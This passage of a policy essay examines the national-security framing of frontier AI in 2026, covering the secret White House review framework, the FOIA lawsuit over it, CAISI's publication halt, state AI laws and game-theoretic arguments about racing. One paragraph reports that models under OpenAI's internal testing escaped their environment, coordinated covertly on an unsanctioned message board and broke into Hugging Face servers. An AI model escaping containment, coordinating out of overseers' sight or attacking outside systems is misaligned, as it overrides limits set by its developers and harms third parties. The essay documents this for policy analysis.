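On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit. In a June 26 letter citing that story, Senator Budd's office (2026) described the reported instruction as one to stop publishing findings from tests of frontier models.

Budd, a Republican, called the NSA's expertise critical and agreed that adversaries might steal American models or tamper with their data. He did not oppose the agency's new role, but he argued that published tests help other researchers. CAISI's reports had also compared Chinese models with American ones and described security weaknesses in DeepSeek's, so that American businesses could avoid them. He asked the White House to let CAISI and the NSA work together and, "to the extent possible", to let CAISI publish.

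The letter is a national security argument for openness, and it is hard to rebut in the case of the DeepSeek reports. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a foreign government can look for the same weaknesses without CAISI's help. If the halt covers those reports, it protects very little and leaves American buyers less informed.

The public lost only a small number of reports, however. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but Budd's letter cites only two published ones, both on DeepSeek models. In late 2024, under its old name, the unit had also published tests of one Anthropic and one OpenAI model, conducted jointly with its British counterpart. The voluntary agreements with companies never promised publication. Still, the published reports were the only tests by the US government that outsiders could read and argue with.

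In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) takes the halt as evidence that secrecy will spread from the order to other agencies. The halt is the best available evidence for that claim because CAISI was responsible for unclassified testing, but the evidence rests on press reports of an unpublished instruction.

### A lawsuit over seven pages

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, which agencies must release unless an exemption applies. On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the complete text of the framework in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). It also asked which companies took part and what law the government was relying on. It sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) lists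 the defendants as the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) requests only the "procedural and contractual architecture", such as the terms of participation and the criteria for granting access. It does not request the benchmark or its thresholds.

The science office soon produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes page after page of gray redactions. The documents showed little more than that Michael Kratsios, who heads the office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the conversation.

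In September the two sides reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On October 30 the government refused to release anything more, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that the government had to supply in place of the documents:

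- The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31.
- A draft of the executive order from May 24, also seven pages, is the only record the government identified on the legal authority for the program.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between June 25 and September 17, that identify trusted partners.

The first message on this list went out five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules for doing so. June 25 was also the day before OpenAI confirmed that only organizations vetted by the government could use GPT-5.6. If a draft of the order is the best record of its legal basis, the search apparently turned up no separate legal opinion on the program.

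The government's reasons for secrecy changed between August and October. In August an official described the framework as unclassified but declined to share it. In October the government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and relied partly on an exemption that covers only classified information. The official may have spoken imprecisely, or someone may have classified the framework later, which federal rules allow in some circumstances even after a document has been requested. Either way, officials had decided to withhold the framework before they publicly gave a security reason, so national security looks more like a legal ground for the secrecy than the cause of it.

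Some of the other grounds are unrelated to securitization. The government says it derived the partner lists from companies' confidential customer lists, which any agency might withhold. It also invoked the usual protections for legal advice and internal deliberation. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims by November 6.

In early September, more than 25 organizations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, signed a letter asking the White House to release its AI framework. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the signatories came from both left and right. A month later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were continuing to push for answers. Conner's list of open questions on October 13 included who had access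 to the framework. By early December, the White House had apparently still not published it.

The secrecy has therefore led to a lively public debate about whether the rules should be public. But outsiders don't know enough to debate whether 30 days is long enough, whether the right officials do the reviewing, or whether the partners are well chosen.

### How mistakes survive, and who benefits

Classification reduces the number of people who can check a test, so fewer mistakes are found. Suppose a classified benchmark asks a model to break into 50 practice systems, and solutions to half of them were in the model's training data. The model would score well from memory, and the NSA would overestimate the model's ability to attack unfamiliar systems. An outside researcher who could see the tasks might notice the problem in an afternoon. Under classification, only cleared officials and perhaps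 a few company employees could notice it, and the employees might hesitate to contradict an agency their employer depends on.

Hickok points out that even many of the people who build a model may lack the clearance to learn how it scored. The security staff of companies that run power grids and hospitals may lack it too, although they would have to defend against the capabilities the benchmark measures.

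No one has shown that the classified benchmark contains an error of this kind, and secrecy makes it nearly impossible to check. The closest real case is the June order against Anthropic. The company and the government disagreed about whether the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was serious, and independent researchers could not help settle the dispute because they had only the company's description of the evidence.

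Another incident shows how much outside evaluators can learn when they have the material. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. METR and Redwood found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 took part in the attack. In its complaint, Protect Democracy contrasts this disclosure with the framework and argues that evaluators can't tell whether the government even tests for such behavior. The comparison is fair, though it depends on OpenAI's choice to invite the evaluators in, and another company could have kept the public as uninformed as the government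 has.

Unequal knowledge also helps established companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that on August 4 the White House previewed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. A company that has read the rules can schedule its releases around them and prepare the right evidence. A newcomer building a closed model may not learn what the government expects until the model is nearly finished.

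Tom Chavez, an investor who supports the lawsuit, argued in a declaration that a secret regime "structurally favors incumbents" because startups have no government-relations departments. Another investor, Griff Bohm, backs companies that check other companies' AI systems. He believes these companies can't build products to meet a standard they can't read, which would leave fewer private firms able to find the errors that cleared officials miss.

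These harms to startups are mostly predictions. Chavez was about to finance two new AI companies when he signed his declaration, so the uncertainty had not stopped him. Open-source developers were excluded from the August preview, but they had less reason to attend because the framework exempts their models. The unequal access to the rules is well documented, but no figures yet show its effect on competition.

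Unpublished criteria would also make it easy to favor a friendly company when choosing partners, and outsiders could not tell favoritism from sound judgment. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that some AI developers have made sizable donations to Trump or to projects connected to him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. That is a reason to publish the criteria, but there is no evidence that anyone has bought a place on the list.

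### Deeks's two black boxes

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks, who worked on national security law in the Biden White House, describes a more general problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). An AI system is a black box because even its developers can't fully explain why it produces a particular output. National security agencies are a black box too, because the public, and often Congress and the courts, can't see what they do. When an agency uses AI in secret, each kind of opacity makes the other worse. An outsider who learned of a decision still wouldn't know why the model had recommended it, and the official responsible might not know either. Deeks worries that this makes it very hard to ensure that decisions are lawful and competent, and that someone can give reasons for them.

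The book is about governments' own use of AI, for instance to sort intelligence or identify military targets. It applies most directly to Trump's June memorandum, which directs defense and intelligence agencies to adopt the best models quickly. It applies less directly to the review of commercial models, because thousands of outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, and the NSA's conclusions about it then matter less.

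The two kinds of opacity do combine when a model is available only to trusted partners. Outsiders cannot test the model, read the government's results or learn why officials restricted it. This was true of GPT-5.6 from late June until OpenAI released it to the public in July, and of Mythos 5 while the government was letting approved organizations back in. Both periods lasted only weeks. If restricted release became normal for the strongest models, the public could be unable to examine them for long periods, and Deeks's warning would apply to commercial AI almost unchanged.

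### What secrecy protects, and who can check it

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation cannot be public, according to Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A published test would also soon stop working, because a developer could train a model on the tasks to make it look safer or more capable than it is, or adjust it to score just below the threshold and escape designation.

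This argument is much weaker for the rest of what the government withholds:

| Withheld | Who has seen it | Would publication help an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks and threshold | Cleared officials, perhaps some company staff | Yes, by revealing what the NSA can detect or exploit |
| Framework text | Officials and selected companies | Very little, apart from details of how the model is guarded |
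| Names of trusted partners | Officials and the companies that supply them | Possibly, by showing hackers where to find early access to a model |
| Criteria for choosing partners | Officials | Hardly at all |
| CAISI's evaluations | Officials and probably the developers | Only if they describe flaws that nobody has fixed |

An agency can normally black out the sensitive parts of a document and release the rest. The government claims that it cannot release even one sentence of the seven-page framework this way, although reporters have already described much of its content. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers faced a similar choice in 1949 and proposed a public statement on the hydrogen bomb that would leave out how to ignite it.

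Defenders of secrecy can also reply that overseers with security clearances can check an agency's tests without exposing them to attackers. Federal law requires the intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", the same words Congress used for atomic energy in 1946. The NSA's classified tests probably fall under that duty. It is less certain that the framework does, because much of the responsibility for it lies with the national cyber director's office and the Treasury, which do not exist mainly to gather intelligence. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, and it gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress.

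The public does not know what the intelligence committees have received. Protect Democracy claims that Congress has not seen the rules, but the group could not know about a confidential briefing. The Democrats who were still demanding answers in October had evidently not received all they wanted. The clearest sign that the committees receive something is Senator Warner's disputed account of what the NSA's director told him about Mythos. Because the work is secret, voters cannot tell whether Warner misheard the briefing or the official who contradicted him was playing down a serious weakness.

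That dispute shows the limits of secret oversight. The overseers are few, they can't discuss what they learn with outside experts, and they may share the assumptions of the agencies that brief them. In 1949 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was well informed about the hydrogen bomb, and some of its members used that knowledge to press for building it faster.

A lawsuit over public records could also let one independent person, the judge, check the framework even if it stayed secret. The judge may read the withheld documents in private and decide whether the government's reasons for withholding them are valid. But judges usually defer to officials on harm to national security, much as the appeals court did when it upheld the second designation of Anthropic.

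### Lawmaking in public

State legislatures kept making AI law in public while federal model review became secret. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes two of the main laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

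Illinois went further in July 2026, a month after Trump's order. Its law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Legislators debated these laws in public and voted on the record, which counts strongly against the idea that security talk closes down debate about AI in general. The laws also let anyone read how OpenAI says it tests its models for dangerous abilities, though not how the government reviews the same models. California allows companies to redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets or security, and it exempts the incident reports from its public records law. But the legislature chose those exceptions openly, and companies must describe in general terms what they have removed and why.

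Federal secrecy affects the states. In September, the California Legislature was considering SB 813, which would create standards on subjects including cybersecurity and how independently models can act. State senator Josh Becker wanted to avoid conflict with the federal framework but wrote in a declaration that "the Legislature cannot harmonize with what it cannot see". Becker added that federal officials were reportedly claiming the power to override state AI laws, so legislators could draft a bill that conflicts with a document they are not allowed to read.

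Congress has had a similar difficulty with Gold Eagle, the Treasury clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July. Companies can share information through it because a 2015 law, which was due to expire on September 30, shields them from liability. A senior official admitted that without renewal the effort was "fundamentally challenged". The House voted for a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defense bill. The Senate approved a much shorter one, and Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wanted unrelated changes first. These disagreements were ordinary and public, but the White House had not disclosed which companies had joined Gold Eagle or on what terms, so members of Congress without private briefings could not assess the program they were debating.

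Congress itself could also have made the review of models more open. In September 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced models to a Department of Energy testing program before release. Anyone can read and criticize that bill. But in June 2026 the Brennan Center still described Congress as "missing in action" on creating an independent testing authority. Disagreement over regulation contributed to that failure at least as much as secrecy did.

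Deliberation has therefore narrowed on which AI models are released, when, and who gets them first, but it has not shrunk overall. The public had no say in those decisions when companies made them alone. But when the US government decides whether a drug or a car is safe enough to sell, it publishes the criteria, and people can challenge how officials apply them. Officials have gained influence over AI releases without accepting that openness, and the public has reportedly also lost access to CAISI's evaluations.

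## Whether the national security framing encourages racing

People who believe that a rival's lead in AI would endanger the nation have a reason to hurry and to accept more risk. If treating AI as a security matter spreads that belief among officials, it increases racing. But officials who see a model as a weapon may also want to restrict access to it. In May 2026, President Trump called off an order on testing AI models because he did not want to risk the US lead over China. Later that year, his administration reportedly asked AI companies to pause some research, and intelligence officials feared that China would steal it.

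### Why states put the nation first

Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, asked in his 2023 doctoral thesis why states so rarely take extraordinary action against dangers that threaten everyone. He used the term "macrosecuritization failure" for cases in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard warns that humanity is in mortal danger and proposes a way out, but states do too little to remove the danger.

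Sears studied three cases in depth: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the making of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. He looked briefly at other dangers, including global warming, nuclear winter and the hole in the ozone layer. In each case, leaders of the great powers could present either humanity or the nation as the thing to protect. Collective action failed when the national framing prevailed, because leaders then feared rival powers more than the danger itself.

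According to Sears, which version wins depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence the government, and what leaders already believe about threats. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of the national framing. When power is shifting between two hostile states, their leaders have reason to talk about national survival and to build weapons, and they might build the weapons even if they talked differently. The Baruch Plan failed, as Sears's argument predicts, but the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union was enough to make it fail.

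The successes are also hard to apply to AI. States restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but no government expected those chemicals to give it a military advantage. The Biological Weapons Convention is a better comparison because it banned weapons during the Cold War, but the Soviet Union violated it. Sears died in March 2023, so the thesis predates the Bletchley summit and nearly all US policy on frontier models.

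Making humanity the thing to protect has its own dangers. Responding to an earlier article by Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that powerful states would decide what protecting humanity requires and could pass off their own interests as everyone's. They also fear that emergency measures against distant, uncertain risks would have no natural limit and could lead to global surveillance. Lewis-Jones (2025) attributes the nuclear powers' refusal to disarm partly to "ontological security", a state's need for a stable sense of its own identity. If so, describing the danger differently would not be enough to change their behavior.

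### Futerman's critique and the replies

In July 2024 Gideon Futerman, an Oxford researcher, applied Sears's thesis to AI in an online essay criticizing Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which argues that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's work and six of "humanity". Of its seven uses of "existential", three describe a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger that AI poses to humanity.

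Word counts show what an author wants to protect, but they don't show that the author's words make anyone race. Futerman used history as evidence that they do. A security establishment that believes it is in a race can keep racing even without an opponent. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb project had failed, and during the Cold War American officials feared a "missile gap" that did not exist.

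Futerman also doubted that a lead would make anyone more careful. Aschenbrenner hoped the United States could build a lead of a year or two and use part of it to work on safety. But officials who have accepted that survival depends on supremacy will be reluctant to give up any of that lead. To do so, they would have to desecuritize AI just when it seemed most powerful.

Futerman's essay suggested that superintelligence might cost so much that only a government could pay for it, in which case framing AI as a national security issue would create a government project that would not otherwise exist. This argument also looks weaker now, because private investors have since paid for rapid progress without any such project.

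Futerman had written that national securitization is dangerous by definition, because it leads to macrosecuritization failure, which Sears defines as a failure to deal with the threat. In one of several objections in the comments, a reader replied that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Futerman conceded the poor wording and could imagine governments acting effectively even when macrosecuritization fails. The argument then depends on whether the historical cases show that national framing caused the failures, and Sears's evidence is weakest on that point.

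Another objection, from a reader, was that political opposition to most AI safety measures was so strong that security officials might be the only people able to persuade a Republican administration to act. Futerman answered that despair about international cooperation is no reason to back an approach with a bad record. The reader's prediction has been fairly accurate so far, since the Trump administration's main review of frontier models came through an order that gives the NSA a leading role.

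### A race that neither side should want

Five months later, Katzke and Futerman (2024) made a different argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, one that does not depend on states caring about humanity. They accept the premises of people who want to race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task). These premises are that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, that states know this, and that they put their own survival first.

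They use those premises to argue against racing. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centers and chip factories before the project is finished. The United States could try to hide the project, but its demand for energy and hardware would probably give it away. If the rival can steal the research instead, it has less reason to attack, but the United States no longer gains a lead by racing.

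A state that avoids war might still lose control of the technology. AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it improved extremely fast, since rivals would otherwise catch up. Such fast improvement would also leave the least time to work out how to control it. Even a controlled superintelligence would let the few people in charge of it overpower their opponents at home, so a US victory could end the democracy it was meant to defend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) builds on this work and adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

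Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma. The payoffs to one of them might look like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

A state does better to race if its rival races, and to hold back if its rival holds back. (The paper's table, read in the usual order, swaps the 0 and the 2, which contradicts its text.) In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Katzke and Futerman stress verification so heavily, since each side mainly needs to know what the other is doing.

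On this account, the national security framing does not have to produce a race. A government that took the dangers to its own survival seriously would want a verified agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The argument is weakest in its assumption about the payoff for racing alone. A leader who expects to win quickly and keep control would put that payoff well above 10, which would turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

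Katzke and Futerman also disagree with Sears about whether states that want to survive can consistently tolerate threats to all of humanity. Sears thought they can't, since no state can outlive its people. Katzke and Futerman reply with an example. Suppose US officials see a 10 percent chance that building superintelligence will end in a fatal loss of control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If the officials consider the second outcome just as bad as the first, they will go ahead, although they know that they are endangering everyone.

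### How enmity turns into haste

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a number to represent how bad a rival's win would be for a team. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can get ahead by skimping on safety. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if the winner, whether itself or a rival, causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins safely, and when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

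A simplified example shows how enmity changes a decision. Suppose the rival's safety level is 0.9, so that its AI will be safe nine times out of ten if it wins. The team can choose care, with safety of 0.9 and a 40 percent chance of winning, or haste, with safety of 0.6 and a 70 percent chance of winning. Its expected payoffs are:

Care: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9 × (1 − e) = 0.36 + 0.54(1 − e)

Haste: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 × (1 − e) = 0.42 + 0.27(1 − e)

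| Enmity (e) | Payoff from care | Payoff from haste |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

Cutting safety to 0.6 benefits a team once e exceeds about 0.78. The cut raises the risk of disaster from 10 percent to 31 percent, because the team wins more often and is more likely to cause a disaster when it wins. If the rival reasons the same way and makes the same cut, the risk reaches 40 percent.

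The officials in Katzke and Futerman's example set e at 1, meaning they considered Chinese superintelligence as bad as a fatal loss of control. If they instead considered it half as bad, and expected China to keep its system under control, a 20 percent chance of Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as their own 10 percent risk of disaster, so they would gain nothing by going ahead.

In the full model, teams choose any level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. There are n teams, and their abilities vary at random between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. In the simplest version, no team knows how able any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than letting another team win, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if the team wins, which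 is ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when gain and cost are equal:

s = μ / (en), or s = 1 if μ is at least en

The risk of disaster is 1 − s. With two teams and μ at 1, the risk is zero until enmity (e) reaches 0.5, then rises to about 38 percent at 0.8 and 50 percent at 1. More hostile language might therefore do no harm when a rivalry is mild but a lot when it is bitter.

The formula contains hostility (e) and the number of racers (n) only as a product, so five companies with e at 0.4 run the same risk as two national projects with e at 1. A government that merged its companies into one project would lower the risk by reducing the number of racers, but it could lose that whole benefit if the merger made the remaining contest more hostile.

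The model also implies that secrecy can reduce risk. In the two-team race with e at 1, the risk rises from 50 percent to about 67 percent if each team knows both teams' abilities, because a team that sees a close competitor cuts more corners. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can prevent the trust needed for an agreement. Governments that want to verify each other's restraint, as Katzke and Futerman recommend, would have to give up some secrecy.

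The model simplifies a lot by assuming that every team has the same level of enmity, that no team can inspect or punish a rival, and that the race happens only once. It is useful mainly because it separates the rivalry from how much each team fears losing.

### Does security talk raise enmity?

If the odds and the rival's behavior stay the same, the national security framing can change the decision only by raising enmity, e. The framing could also make the rival look less careful. If the rival's safety were 0.5 instead of 0.9, haste would be the better choice once e exceeded 0.6. Either way, the claim that the framing encourages racing needs evidence that security language changes what decision-makers believe, and Armstrong and colleagues take e as given.

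Neither the 2025 Gallup survey nor Zhang and Dafoe's experiment suggests that security language has much effect on the public. Most Americans want to win the AI race, but apparently not if doing so makes disaster much more likely.

Officials matter more than the public here, and some of them, such as Clayton, talk as if e were high. But these remarks don't show whether the security framing caused the belief or only reflects it. A better study would compare officials who were given the same facts about China in different terms, or the same officials before and after AI became a security matter. Scientists in the hydrogen bomb debate had the same information but disagreed about whether to hurry, which is a reason for caution.

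### Safeguards weakened to stay ahead

It is easier to show that officials and companies cite the race when they remove safeguards. The underlying belief, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice," is that a country should give up safety oversight because dominance in AI will make it secure. This makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down, and extra speed improves security more than oversight would. Abiri doubts all three. For instance, the performance gap between US and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. Those figures date from early 2025, but a lead that can shrink so fast is a poor reason to weaken rules permanently.

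In January 2025 the White House justified revoking President Biden's AI order by calling its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons and wrote that democracies should lead the global competition. Abiri sees a similar pattern in China. The government's final rules for generative AI, issued in July 2023, dropped a plan to license every service in advance but kept security assessments and content controls. Abiri admits that Beijing's internal debates are hidden, so scholars must infer its reasons from public statements. Officials may have been as concerned with economic growth as with the United States.

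Companies that want fewer rules would seek deregulation even if China had no AI industry, and Abiri thinks the belief in a race with China persists partly because it suits them. The race might therefore be their excuse for seeking it, though the excuse sometimes fails, as it did when the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws.

Trump's decision in May 2026 is stronger evidence because a president weakened a specific check and gave rivalry as the reason. Lawfare reports that the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand. The version Trump signed in June cut the early access period from 90 days to 30.

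There are other explanations for the delay. Some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend. Fortune (2026) attributes the delay to technology billionaires who had lobbied Trump not to sign. The lobbying can also explain why the access period shrank, but the scheduling problem can't. If the lobbyists warned Trump about China, the security and lobbying explanations are both true, and the security argument made the lobbying work. The practical effect was small in any case, because the program was voluntary in both versions.

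Trump's reasoning also supports Futerman's doubt that a lead makes anyone careful. When teams in the race model know each other's abilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e. A bigger lead should therefore make the leader more careful, but Trump cited the lead as a reason to be less careful.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that talk of an arms race with China makes a looser safety standard acceptable for military AI. Engineers in safety-critical fields first decide how much risk is acceptable and then have to show that a system stays within that limit. Under a common industrial standard, for example, a safety system at the strictest level may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The paper argues that AI developers have replaced such limits with tests of what a model can do in general.

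Their main example is Task Force Lima, which the Defense Department set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI for military use. In their account, it tested general capabilities instead of starting from established safety practice, and it ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Meanwhile, the Navy's chief information officer did not recommend commercial models for operations and warned that they had security vulnerabilities. Trump's June 2026 memorandum continued the push for speed.

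Khlaaf and West also offer evidence that rivalry need not lower standards. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed methods for setting acceptable risks from nuclear power at the height of the arms race with the Soviet Union. Starr thought the public's values should help determine those limits, and that leaving them to experts alone was a mark of autocracy. If the nuclear race produced stricter methods, a contest with China cannot be the whole reason for looser ones in AI. The novelty of AI and the companies' commercial interests probably matter too. Khlaaf and West's doubts that AI was as capable as its developers claimed now look mistaken, but weak limits are more worrying if the systems are powerful.

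### When the NSA slows things down

The best evidence against the claim comes from a single news report. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios on December 6 that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. VandeHei writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", but does not name the models or explain what authority officials used. Two known interventions, the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 and the export order against Anthropic, fit the description, but neither was secret and the NSA does not appear to have ordered either.

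VandeHei also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work. It is unclear whether all of them did.

Official and company statements, as the press describes them, confirm the discoveries in this account but not the request to pause, for which Axios is the only source. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said jointly that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The White House promoted the statement along with one from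 Clayton, who called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". That week, US officials had urged a faster switch to new encryption, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

If the request happened, it complicates the claim that national security fears speed up development. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. That fear seems to have been a reason to stop, because a secret discovery about encryption endangers the United States as soon as a rival copies it. Katzke and Futerman similarly argued that superintelligence research that a rival can steal may help the rival as much as its developer.

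The request also covered only one line of research. Asking companies to stop looking for ways to break encryption does not slow their work on more capable models in general, and a government could hold back the most dangerous applications while speeding up everything else.

### Slower releases and slower development

A company that delays a model's release can still use it internally, including to help build the next one. Delays may protect the public from hackers while the race continues at full speed behind closed doors. The events of 2026 affected release and development differently:

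| Event | Effect on release | Effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| Trump rejects the first testing order, May | Less time for the government to examine a model first | None directly |
| Restricted launch of GPT-5.6, June | Public access delayed by weeks | None known |
| NSA holds back unreleased models, as Axios reports | Slower | Unknown |
| Request to pause encryption research, as Axios reports | None known | One line of research slowed, if the companies agreed |
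| *Pacing the Frontier* letter, July | None directly | Would slow AI research done by AI, if governments acted on it |

Most of the known government interventions slowed releases, which is weak evidence against racing. The call to slow development came mainly from inside the industry. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were asking for the ability to control the speed of AI research once AI systems do much of it. Their appeal to the government suggests they did not expect their employers to manage this alone. Commercial competition also creates a race, which would continue without the national security framing.

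In September the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump refused because he sees AI as a contest with China, and that he and his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as exaggerated or self-serving. The suspicion of self-interest is reasonable, because a slowdown could protect the companies already in front. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a more limited step, in which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike the government's reviews before release, this would slow development itself.

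Trump had a chance to test whether China would also slow down. In early October, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six US technology companies. The accord could reduce racing among those companies, but it gives neither government a way to check what the other is building.

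## The case for security treatment and ways to limit its costs

Security treatment would be worth its drawbacks if nothing else could keep the most capable AI models away from hostile governments and terrorists. Two works make that case. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) calls for military-grade secrecy and a project led by the US government. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that rival powers restrain one another by threatening sabotage.

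### Guarding the weights

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with theft. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A spy who copies the file containing them gets the product of years of research and billions of dollars' worth of computing. Aschenbrenner also worried about unpublished research methods, which an employee can memorize and a rival could use to train its own models.

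He thought no AI company could stop a determined foreign intelligence service without the government's help. His remedies included data centers cut off from the internet and guarded like military bases, researchers with security clearances who work in secure rooms, and regular mock attacks by the NSA.

This part of the case assumes only that foreign spies can steal the weights and that the theft would give them something their own country could not soon build. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) classes Aschenbrenner's essay as national securitization based on a threat from a rival. But it also cites weight protection as an example of a national measure that helps everyone, because security that stops China from copying a model also stops criminals. The main objection is that the benefit shrinks as the rival's own models improve, and Chinese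 models were already close behind by early 2025.

Companies can improve security without being ordered to. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei, its CEO, called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A careful company therefore risks falling behind careless ones, which is a good reason for the government to require the same security from all of them.

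Aschenbrenner went further and predicted a government project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. "No startup can handle superintelligence," he wrote. He imagined the companies working with the government much as defense contractors do. He also argued that an elected president, checked by the courts and Congress, would be a more legitimate authority over a system that could overpower armies than a company's board would.

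The case for the project assumes more than the case for the security measures. It assumes that superintelligence is close, that it would give its owner a decisive advantage, and that the government would handle it more carefully than companies would. The third assumption is the weakest. Constitutional checks work badly on secret programs, as the hydrogen bomb decision showed, and in June 2026 the government accidentally cut some of the NSA's own analysts off from a model they were using. Futerman's doubt that officials would ever use a lead to improve safety also applies here. Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in how people saw AI's future because, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out, he founded an AI investment firm.

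### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

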